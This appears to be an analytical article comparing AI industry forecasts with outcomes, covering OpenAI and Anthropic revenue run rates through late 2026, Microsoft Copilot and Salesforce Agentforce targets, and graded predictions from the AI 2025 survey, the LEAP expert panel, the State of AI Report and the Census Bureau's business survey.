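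Free users matter more now that OpenAI sells advertising. In April 2026 it forecast $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for the year and $100 billion by 2030. By the end of November, ads were bringing in an annualized $3 billion, but OpenAI will very likely miss its 2026 forecast because sales were much lower earlier in the year. In the spring, the ad pilot had only recently passed an annualized $100 million, or about $8 million a month. Even if sales had jumped to November's rate of $250 million a month in April and stayed there through December, they would total $2.25 billion.

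### Missed sales targets in early 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* report behind the user figure, published in late April 2026, also said that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year. Its unnamed sources linked the misses to Anthropic's gains among programmers and large companies. EMARKETER adds that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had told colleagues that the company might not be able to afford more computing contracts if revenue did not grow.

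Friar and Altman answered with a joint statement: "We are totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". In that sentence they deny disagreeing about spending but do not deny missing the sales targets. Nothing else in the public record contradicts the *Journal* on the missed targets.

The misses depend on how high the targets were set as well as on sales. Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic aims to nearly triple annualized revenue in 2026, sources say* (October 2025) reported that OpenAI was on pace for a run rate above $20 billion by the end of that year. By April 2026 OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, so it reached the $20 billion level at most four months late and possibly on time. A company can meet a yearly goal and then miss monthly ones if it raises its expectations after each good result.

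The misses were also a poor guide to the rest of 2026, and a forecast extrapolated from them in April would have been wrong by August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that third-quarter revenue was nearly three times the figure of a year earlier. The rise of nearly 50 percent from the second quarter implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.7 billion, or a little more than $2 billion a month, so nearly all the acceleration came after June. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the first half of the year very hard, according to *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), which links the recovery to GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work. The Straits Times also cites aggressive price cuts.

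### How $70 billion became $50 billion

*Scoop: OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) reported on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI's run rate had grown by more than 70 percent since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. Nine days later, the *Financial Times* put the figure at about $50 billion.

*OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI's own investors’* (Dina, 2026) reports conflicting accounts of where the $70 billion figure came from. According to the *Financial Times*, OpenAI's investors produced it when they tried to compare the company directly with Anthropic. Reuters said OpenAI had itself indicated the figure to investors at a separate event, while a CNN source said it did not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one investor's estimate, made after Friar said the run rate had grown 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September.

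The usual explanation is that the $70 billion estimate counted partner sales gross, as Anthropic does, while OpenAI counts some of them net. Mills reported that the aim was to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue for an apples-to-apples comparison. This can explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If partners keep $20 of every $100, as in the earlier example, gross accounting would raise $50 billion to at most $62.5 billion, even if OpenAI made every sale through a partner. To reach $70 billion, partners would have to keep at least 29 percent of all customer payments. That is possible only if the estimate included a lot of money that OpenAI never receives, such as what Microsoft's cloud customers pay Microsoft for OpenAI's models.

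The Information's account suggests that the estimate came from a simpler mistake. In mid-August, reporters had put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion. An investor who mistook that for the end-of-June figure and added Friar's 70 percent would get about $68 billion, or "almost $70 billion". But the 70 percent covered the whole quarter, and half of that growth had already happened by mid-August. This explanation is a guess, and it does not rule out some grossing up.

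OpenAI's booked revenue supports the lower figure of $50 billion. Growth of 70 percent to that level means the run rate was about $29 billion at the end of June. If it grew steadily from there, OpenAI would have booked about $9.7 billion in the quarter, close to the $10 billion it reported to investors. Steady growth from $41 billion to $70 billion would have brought in about $13.6 billion.

Dina cites a person who told The Information that the $40 billion figure for August included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

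A day after the *Financial Times* story, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its run rate to reach or exceed $70 billion by the end of the year. Less than two weeks earlier, that figure had been mistakenly reported as the current run rate. In late November the run rate was still about $50 billion, so OpenAI would have needed to grow by 40 percent in a single month to reach $70 billion, compared with 70 percent in the whole third quarter.

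One OpenAI forecast for 2026 proved too low. The company had expected business revenue, which started at 40 percent of the total, to match consumer revenue by the end of the year. Friar said in mid-August that business revenue had already passed consumer revenue, according to 网通社's *OpenAI企业业务收入超预期 成为主要收入来源* (2026). *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) credits coding agents in particular.

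The business share of OpenAI's revenue rose because business sales grew. In the spring, businesses accounted for 40 percent of a $24 billion run rate, or about $10 billion, and consumers for the other $14 billion. At the end of September, businesses accounted for more than half of a $50 billion run rate. Business revenue therefore rose to at least 2.6 times its spring level in about five months, while consumer revenue grew by up to 74 percent.

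### Anthropic's projections and its revenue

In October 2025 Anthropic's run rate was close to $7 billion. Reuters reported that the company was on track to meet its internal goal of $9 billion by the end of the year, and that its base case for the end of 2026 was $20 billion and its best case was $26 billion.

Anthropic hit the first goal almost exactly and passed the others within months. Willison (2026) collected the run rates the company announced: about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion on February 12, more than $30 billion on April 6 and more than $47 billion in May. VentureBeat reports $19 billion for March, so Anthropic passed its base case and its best case within a few weeks of each other, about nine months early. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reports $65 billion for the end of July. The company's stock-market filing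 of November 10 gives $81 billion for October 31, up 14 percent from a month earlier by Ehsan's calculation.

People most often quote a different figure, $70 billion in revenue in 2028. It comes from The Information's *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow in 2028*, which cited a person with knowledge of Anthropic's finances. According to the article, Anthropic raised its most optimistic forecasts by roughly 13 to 28 percent over the summer of 2025 and projected "as much as" $70 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* kept "as much as" in its first sentence, but its headline described a bet on reaching $70 billion. That figure was the top of a range, and the base case has drawn far less attention.

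The Decoder lists Anthropic's optimistic forecast for the revenue it would book in each year: $4.7 billion in 2025, $15.2 billion in 2026, $38.9 billion in 2027 and $70 billion in 2028. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, so the forecast, made when the year was already half over, was about 2 percent too high. The 2026 forecast was far too low, and Anthropic had passed it by the end of June. It booked $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, or $33.2 billion in nine months.

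Anthropic's $81 billion run rate extrapolates recent sales over a full year, so it can't be compared directly with the $70 billion in revenue projected for 2028. If sales hold at October's pace through December, Anthropic will book about $53 billion in 2026, well above the 2027 projection but below the 2028 one.

If sales stay at October's level, Anthropic will book about $81 billion in 2027 and pass the 2028 projection a year early. The company warns in its filing that growth will slow, perhaps sharply. Nolan (2026) reports two other risks in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. The company's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which works out to more than $8 billion. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies, and it may lose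 such revenue if it enforces them.

The concentration of sales among a few customers also helps explain why the forecasts were so far off. When five customers provide a quarter of sales, one customer's decision to use Claude in a new product can change the total by several percent, and Anthropic has little past data for predicting such decisions. Growth was also broad, with the number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rising from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026.

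Claude Code accounted for a little over a fifth of the growth in Anthropic's revenue run rate between October 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $7 billion in that period, while Claude Code's rose from nearly $1 billion to more than $2.5 billion. VentureBeat attributes Anthropic's growth largely to Claude Code, a bigger share than these figures support. Claude Code may account for more of the growth since February, and other companies' coding tools, such as Cursor, also run on Anthropic's models.

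VentureBeat reports that OpenAI argued internally that Anthropic's April revenue figure of $30 billion was about $8 billion too high, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its products through Amazon and Google, including the cloud companies' cut. According to Nolan, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue goes through cloud marketplaces. For their cut to be $8 billion, the cloud companies would have to keep more than half of what customers pay there, which seems high for a reseller. The dispute does not change the verdict on the forecasts, because cutting the October figure by the same proportion still leaves about $59 billion, more than twice the best-case forecast.

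### When demand outruns the plan

At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2026, Amodei said that the company had "tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year" and had seen 80x. He blamed this for the shortage of computing capacity.

The 80x figure is an annualized rate for one quarter. At that rate, revenue multiplies by about 3 in three months, compared with about 1.8 under the tenfold yearly growth that Anthropic planned for. Starting from $9 billion, the plan would have given a run rate of $16 billion at the end of March. The actual run rate was about $27 billion, or about 1.7 times the plan. VentureBeat says in a caption that growth exceeded Anthropic's forecasts by a factor of eight, but that would be true only if the first quarter's pace had lasted all year, and it did not. The run rate was about 1.9 times the planned level at the end of July and 1.3 times at the end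 of October. Tenfold growth would mean $90 billion by the end of December, and Anthropic looks likely to end somewhat above that.

Amodei's tenfold plan is also hard to reconcile with the targets that Reuters reported. Tenfold growth from $9 billion would be $90 billion, far above the best case of $26 billion. He may have been describing the plan for computing capacity, which a cautious company would set above its revenue target, or a plan that management revised after October. Tenfold growth had a precedent, since Anthropic said in February that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Anthropic beat the Reuters targets fourfold but was only about a third ahead of Amodei's plan.

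Even a factor of 1.7 is hard to absorb, because a company has to order data center capacity long before it can use it. Anthropic had signed deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but most of that capacity was not due until late 2026 or early 2027. In April it acknowledged "inevitable strain on our infrastructure", which made Claude slower and less reliable at busy times. Three bugs unrelated to demand also made Claude Code worse for several weeks. In May Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. According to VentureBeat, the capacity was available because Musk's own chatbot, Grok, had attracted fewer users than it could serve.

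As with OpenAI after the GPT-5 launch, the shortage means that Anthropic's sales in the spring understate demand, by an unknown amount.

Anthropic's shortage of chips was profitable at first. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) calculates that the company's revenue per dollar spent on computing infrastructure rose from 67 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to more than $2 in the second quarter of 2026. To catch up, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

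Anthropic has since committed to much more computing capacity. Tully counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70 percent of it non-cancellable, and Rijo puts total computing commitments in the amended filing at $895.4 billion. That is about eleven years of sales at October's pace, although the payments are spread over years in which Anthropic expects to grow. In 2026 a forecast that was too low made Anthropic's service somewhat less reliable and led it to spend a few billion dollars on short-term rentals. A forecast that is too high would now leave it paying hundreds of billions for chips that its customers do not need. Friar reportedly had the same worry about OpenAI's contracts in the spring, when sales were running below target.

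### Copilot seats and a billion agents

Unlike Anthropic, companies that sell office software can offer AI mostly to their existing customers. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that companies buy as an addition to Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that it had sold 15 million paid Copilot seats, compared with more than 450 million paid commercial seats for its office software. About one seat in thirty therefore had Copilot a little over two years after it went on general sale.

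Microsoft had published no target for seats sold by then, so this low share does not mean it missed one. The 450 million is a ceiling on sales, and no serious forecaster would have expected every office worker to have a paid assistant within two years. Paid seats also measure access rather than use.

Sales quotas come closer to a forecast. In December 2025 The Information reported that some Microsoft sales units had cut their growth targets for Foundry, a platform on which customers build their own AI applications and agents. In one American unit, fewer than a fifth of salespeople had met a target of 50 percent growth, and managers lowered it to about 25 percent for the next year. Microsoft replied that The Information had confused growth targets with sales quotas and that it had not lowered its total quotas for AI products. Both accounts can be true, because a company can cut one unit's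 growth target while its overall quota rises. Managers may set a quota high to push their staff, but they rarely want four in five of them to miss it, so the 50 percent target was probably also a bad forecast. Because it covered Foundry, it is not direct evidence about Copilot.

In September 2024, Salesforce launched Agentforce, a product for building AI agents that answer customers or qualify sales leads, and said it aimed to have one billion agents on the platform by the end of 2025. In December 2025, it reported 18,500 Agentforce deals since the launch, about 9,500 of them paid.

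One customer can run many agents, but Salesforce would still have needed about 54,000 agents per deal, or 105,000 per paid deal, to reach its target of a billion. A large retailer could reach those numbers by counting each customer conversation as a separate agent, so the target meant little without a definition. By any ordinary count, Salesforce missed it by several orders of magnitude. Thousands of companies did pay for a new kind of business software within about a year, which is a respectable start even though it looks like a failure next to the target.

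### Whether OpenAI's misses were Anthropic's gains

The *Journal*'s sources tied OpenAI's missed sales targets to Anthropic's success with programmers and large companies. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI grew slowly in the first half of 2026 while Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled.

Revenue that OpenAI expected but did not get can explain less than half of Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's run rate rose by about $21 billion between the end of 2025 and April 6, when OpenAI was taking in $24 billion a year. Even if OpenAI had fallen 20 percent short of its targets and all the missing revenue had gone to Anthropic, that would be $6 billion a year, less than a third of Anthropic's gain. If one also accepts OpenAI's complaint and takes $8 billion off Anthropic's figure, the share is still less than half. Most of the growth must have come from spending that OpenAI had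 not expected to get, such as new budgets for coding agents or purchases by customers of both companies.

Revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic grew by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter. The Straits Times describes this as OpenAI regaining momentum while Anthropic slowed, which is true relative to each company's own recent growth. But OpenAI's revenue stayed at nearly the same proportion of Anthropic's, about 58 percent in the second quarter and 59 percent in the third. The companies count partner sales differently, so this ratio is a poor measure of their relative size, but it should have changed if customers had shifted from one to the other.

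Run rates show more movement within the quarter. From mid-August to the end of September OpenAI's rose by about $10 billion, while Anthropic's rose by about $6 billion in the two months from the end of July. In October Anthropic's rose by $10 billion, while OpenAI's had stopped growing. Some customers may have moved their spending to whichever company had the better or cheaper model that month, or Anthropic may have been short of chips in late summer and then got more of them, or both. Companies that use both suppliers could settle the question by publishing their monthly spending on each, but few have a reason to publish it.

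## Independent forecasters and their graded predictions

The organizers of a forecasting survey collect predictions until a closing date. When the forecast date arrives, they *resolve* each question by applying a rule chosen in advance and recording the outcome. Every answer counts, so respondents can't drop a forecast that went wrong the way a company can drop an unpublished target.

The Brier score, which is common for yes-or-no questions, is one of the scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event probability *p* gets a penalty of (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 60 percent and says so has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she says 100 percent instead, her expected penalty is 0.40.

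### The AI 2025 survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey of this kind from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) count 421 respondents in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. Respondents could skip any question. The results in the table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome, and the last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

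| Question (value at the end of 2025) | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1.0 = expert reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software bugs | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
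| FrontierMath, very hard math problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* concludes that the median of respondents' median forecasts was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern. The conclusion about benchmarks is a little generous, because the median was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath but 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench.

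Actual revenue was 1.9 times the forecast. Public concern about AI isn't a measure of uptake, but forecasts of it show whether forecasters can predict how much the public will notice AI. They expected concern to rise by about 1.6 percentage points, and it rose by about 0.2. The result depends on which months of Gallup's polling are averaged, but in December 2025 alone, when the figure was 1 percent, the forecast was still double that.

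The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. Three of these questions resolved, all as yes. The median respondent had given a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Brier penalties for these forecasts are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Three questions are too few to show that the respondents forecast poorly, though. If the last one had resolved as no, the average penalty would have been 0.12.

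Resolving that last question took judgment. In May 2025 the organizers expected to mark it ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced the rating system it referred to, but they eventually resolved it as yes. Resolving the revenue question required an estimate because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had bought the social network X, whose sales have little to do with AI. Eli Lifland decided how the questions resolved and had also submitted forecasts, so he kept his name off the public leaderboard.

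### The revenue miss and the disputed baseline

Revenue was the survey's only measure of uptake. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress and finished third in the survey, answered the revenue question in December 2024 and graded herself a year later on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had expected the three companies' combined revenue run rate to grow 3.8-fold, from about $4.5 billion to about $17 billion. It grew 6.8-fold, to about $30.5 billion.

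Part of the error came from the starting figure. The survey told respondents that the combined run rate was $4.7 billion, a sum that included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI, with the benefit of hindsight, puts OpenAI at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion at the end of 2024, or $6.4 billion together (xAI would add about $0.1 billion). If forecasters chose a growth multiple and applied it to the number they had been given, the same multiple can be applied to the corrected baseline:

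| | Forecast | Baseline used | Growth multiple | Same multiple from $6.4 billion | Outcome | Shortfall remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median respondent | $16 billion | $4.7 billion | 3.4 | $21.8 billion | $30.4 billion | 60% |
| Cotra | $17 billion | $4.5 billion | 3.8 | $24.2 billion | $30.5 billion | 47% |

The correction cuts Cotra's shortfall from $13.5 billion to $6.3 billion. Actual revenue was 1.8 times her original forecast and 1.26 times the corrected one. This fits her view that a better baseline makes her only somewhat too pessimistic. Epoch AI thinks the baseline explains less. Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, and even threefold growth from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. By that calculation, more than three quarters of the median respondent's shortfall remains. Both calculations leave a large error from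 underestimating growth, since revenue grew to 4.8 times even the higher baseline.

Some respondents may have forecast the wrong quantity. Cotra remembers misreading the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which came out very close to $17 billion, so her forecast would have been nearly right for that quantity. She rejects this explanation because she thinks she must have multiplied the baseline, a run rate, but she is reconstructing her reasoning a year later. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations respondents left on this question and found that nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two referred to the full year, and 22 were too vague to classify.

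The survey text also mentioned OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025 and noted that this implied a higher run rate by December, but the median respondent seems to have discounted this. A year's booked revenue equals the average run rate over that year. To meet the projection from a starting run rate of $5.5 billion, OpenAI therefore had to end the year at about $17.7 billion if its run rate rose by the same amount each month, or about $21 billion if it rose by the same percentage. A lower starting point would require a higher finish. Either figure, for OpenAI alone, is above the median forecast for all three companies. OpenAI did end 2025 at around $20 billion, so in this case the company's own projection was a better guide than the independent forecasts, though those were easier to grade.

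Cybench, the benchmark with the largest forecasting error, also had an outdated baseline. The organizers told respondents that the best score was 35 percent, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45 percent with OpenAI's o1 model. If respondents had added their expected gain of 27 points to 45 percent, they would have forecast 72 percent, halving the error.

### Many forecasters, few outcomes

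Of the 421 people in the sample, 317 answered the revenue question, and 111 of those gave a usable range. Their forecasts can be checked against only one outcome, 2025 revenue. Averaging many answers cancels out the mistakes that individuals make separately, but not a mistake they share, such as relying on the same outdated baseline.

Other groups answered the same question and were also too low. On the forecasting platform Metaculus (2024), seven forecasters gave a median of $15.7 billion, with a middle half from $8.7 billion to $29.8 billion. In February 2025, nine forecasters from a Harvard AI safety student group gave a median of $18.2 billion, with a middle half from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion, according to Metaculus' *Lab revenues* (2025). The outcome fell in the top quarter of both distributions, which should happen one time in four even to a perfectly calibrated forecaster. These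 groups add little independent evidence, because they are small and probably drew on the same public revenue figures.

The survey ranges suggest that respondents were not overconfident in general. Averaged over the seven questions in the table, about 77 percent of the ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80 percent respondents were aiming for. Revenue was the exception, at 58 percent. But each question had only one outcome, so one surprising year for AI sales could produce such a low figure even if respondents had chosen sensible ranges.

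Binksmith and colleagues found that most answers were positively correlated, so respondents who were optimistic about one benchmark tended to be optimistic about the others. The outcomes are linked too, because a single new model can raise the best scores in coding, cybersecurity and mathematics at once. Five roughly accurate benchmark forecasts therefore count for less than five independent successes. Timing also mattered because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. By the AI Futures Project's count, 275 of 413 forecasters answered after the announcement, when they already knew that the best FrontierMath score had jumped from 2 to 24 percent.

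The organizers recruited through their own mailing list, networks and posts on X, so the respondents were not typical of AI researchers, let alone the public. Half expected that by 2030 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People with these views should, if anything, overestimate AI revenue, yet they greatly underestimated it. Epoch AI argues that this self-selection makes the revenue result more striking. Self-selection is also a likely cause of the error on public concern, because people who worry about AI may overestimate how soon others will.

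### Cotra's forecast for December 2026

For 2026, Cotra forecast a combined run rate (December revenue multiplied by 12) of $110 billion for the same three companies. Her 20th percentile was $60 billion and her 80th was $300 billion. She describes $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion. A fivefold increase would be about $152 billion. The dollar figure is the one to grade because she stated it as her median, though she may have intended a higher one.

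The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $105 billion by August 2026, according to You and Bye. The company figures given earlier add up to about $121 billion for the end of September (almost $50 billion at OpenAI and $71 billion at Anthropic), so the two companies passed Cotra's median at least three months early. Including xAI would change the total little, as its run rate was below $1 billion before SpaceX acquired it.

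OpenAI's run rate was also about $50 billion at the end of November, so the best estimate for the end of October is about $131 billion. How far that is above the forecast depends on the difference between gross and net accounting described earlier. The table shows how much this could matter if partners keep at most 20 percent of OpenAI's sales, as assumed in the previous section, and if OpenAI is right that Anthropic's April figure of $30 billion was $8 billion too high.

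| Basis | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Compared with $110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion | 19% above |
| Both gross | Up to $62.5 billion | $81 billion | Up to $143.5 billion | Up to 30% above |
| Both net | $50 billion | About $59 billion | About $109 billion | About level |

The reported figures are the fairest comparison, because Cotra's starting figure of $30.5 billion was also an unadjusted sum of the companies' reported numbers. But Anthropic's share of the total has grown from about 30 percent at the end of 2025 to about 62 percent now, so its method of counting inflates the total more than it used to. Some of the growth being compared with the forecast comes from this shift.

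The forecast can't be graded until the end of December. The reported total would have to fall by 16 percent to end below Cotra's median, which is unlikely, although the holidays make December a risky month to measure. If Anthropic adds another $10 billion in each of the last two months and OpenAI stays flat, the total will be about $151 billion, almost exactly the fivefold increase she described. Revenue would have to more than double within two months to exceed her 80th percentile of $300 billion.

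### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, has regularly surveyed a panel of experts, known as LEAP, since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts selected by the institute: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

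LEAP includes a direct question about intensity of use. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist in 4 percent of US work hours in 2025, 8 percent in 2027 and 18 percent in 2030. The median member of the public expected 10 percent in 2030. Experts also gave a level they thought use had a 75 percent chance of exceeding, and the median for 2030 was 9 percent.

As with revenue, the baseline shown to panelists was wrong. It was 2 percent, taken from an early version of a paper by the economist Alexander Bick and his colleagues. A later version estimated that between 1.6 and 6.6 percent of work hours involved generative AI in November 2024. Murphy and colleagues took the midpoint, 4.1 percent, and in their summary they describe the forecast as a rise from 4.1 to 18 percent, although the panelists had never seen the 4.1 percent figure.

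The median expert was therefore predicting that the share of hours assisted by AI would double in 2025, from 2 to 4 percent. On the revised estimate, workers had already reached 4 percent in November 2024, more than half a year before LEAP's first survey. Unless use then stopped growing for a year, the 2025 forecast was too low. However, this conclusion depends on the midpoint of the revised estimate. If the true figure for November 2024 was close to 1.6 percent, use would have had to grow to two and a half times that level to reach 4 percent, and the forecast may have been too high.

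It's unclear how the corrected baseline would change the 2030 forecast. Experts who estimated the 2030 level directly, for instance by imagining how a typical office will work then, would still answer 18 percent. Experts who expected a ninefold rise from 2 percent would now answer about 37 percent, nine times the corrected 4.1 percent. If the 18 percent forecast stands, it implies growth of about 28 percent a year over six years, compared with 44 percent from the baseline that panelists saw, so a forecast that looked bold when the panel made it is now fairly modest.

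The sharpest criticism of LEAP concerns a different question, which gave panelists three descriptions of AI in 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that even the slow scenario was ambitious, because it included AI that could do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs and robots that could make coffee in some homes. The critic argued that this left no option for panelists who expected less, and that the label "slow" may have raised everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that panelists chose the best-matching scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened.

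The institute conceded another objection. The question asked what share of LEAP panelists would pick each scenario in 2030, but the report presented the average answer as a probability, such as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the forum, compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to win 55 percent of the vote could have a far higher than 55 percent chance of winning. One author at first defended the presentation, saying that asking people to predict their peers' judgment is an established method, but the institute later changed the report's wording. Neither objection affects the forecast of work hours, in which panelists predicted a percentage that a survey can measure.

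AI's abilities have also grown faster than LEAP's experts forecast. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, judged by how long they take a human expert. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). More than 80 percent of the growth expected by December had occurred in under three weeks. The experts' long-term views have changed much less. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale up to 10, rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

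### Analyst firms and annual predictions

Market research firms publish many predictions with deadlines, but few can be graded as cleanly as a survey question. Forrester, which advises companies on technology, reviewed its own record in *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* The review covers "some of" the year's hits and misses, and the first hit listed is a prediction that the US would not ban TikTok or force its sale in 2025. Because Forrester chose which predictions to review after the results were in, the review can't be used to calculate an accuracy rate.

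Gartner has forecast how many AI projects companies will abandon. Such a forecast has a deadline, but it is hard to grade because nobody keeps a register of AI projects and people define a project differently. A company that tests ten chatbots and keeps the best one has abandoned 90 percent of its projects if each test counts as a project, but none if the whole search counts as one. Surveys of managers have the same problem, since the answers depend on how each manager defines a project. Even a correct figure would be a poor measure of uptake, because cheap trials encourage companies to start more projects and to abandon more of them.

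The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, keeps a fuller record. Each edition ends with around ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them all. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if partial hits count as half. The most recent batch did worst on full hits, with two out of ten, and had five partial hits. The authors grade their own predictions and acknowledge that readers should be suspicious of the partial hits.

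A 48 percent hit rate is hard to interpret because the predictions come without probabilities. It would be excellent if each event had a 20 percent chance of happening and poor if each had an 80 percent chance. The forecasters argue that most of their predictions concern unusual events, which is plausible. But they did not record beforehand how likely they thought each one was, so their accuracy can't be measured with a Brier score.

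In an analysis of the 2018 to 2024 editions, predictions about industry, a category that includes adoption, products and company behavior, scored 75 percent with half credit, the highest of any topic. Investment and geopolitics scored lowest, at 38 percent each. There were ten predictions about industry and four on each of the other two topics. If two of the industry hits had been misses, the industry score would have been 55 percent, below the average for all topics.

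The forecasters found that their misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. They graded this a miss in 2024, though spending later passed that level. By the measures used for company targets, this was a timing error, but the yearly grading recorded only a miss.

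## Businesses' expectations of their own AI use

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has asked businesses about their expected use of AI. It also asks about current use, so the forecasts and the outcomes come from the same source.

### How the survey pairs a forecast with an outcome

Each year the U.S. Census Bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses from its register of private, nonfarm employers and splits them into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business is surveyed every twelve weeks, up to five times a year. Answering is voluntary, according to the Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 16 percent of businesses responded during the first winter of AI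 questions. By late 2025 each survey drew about 20,000 responses, or roughly 10 percent of a panel. The Bureau weights the answers to represent all employers, and each employer counts equally in the national rate, regardless of size.

The survey asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", then whether the respondent thought it would be using AI during the next six months. The level error is the share of businesses that report using AI minus the share that, six months earlier, had expected to use it. Both figures cover the same kind of business and use the same weights, so many of the survey's biases largely cancel out. The forecast also can't start from an outdated baseline, which was the problem in the AI 2025 survey.

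The two questions do not match exactly, though, because one covers the next six months and the other covers the last two weeks. A retailer that uses AI only to write its holiday advertisements could correctly say in September that it will use AI in the next six months, and correctly say in March that it has not used AI in the last two weeks. Its answers would still add to the measured error. "Do not know" answers can have the same effect. Bonney and colleagues keep these answers in the total, and some respondents who did not know whether their business used AI now still said it would in future. If they still don't know six months later, they count as expected users but not as actual ones. Businesses would therefore seem to overestimate their use slightly even if their forecasts were accurate.

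### Slower than expected, then faster, then close

Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, made this comparison with survey data from 2023 to 2026. They found that businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then faster for a short period, and more recently at close to the expected rate. On average, expected use was within 2 percentage points of actual use, but accuracy varied greatly across industries, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. (The paper also tests whether early adopters got what they wanted from AI, with mixed results.)

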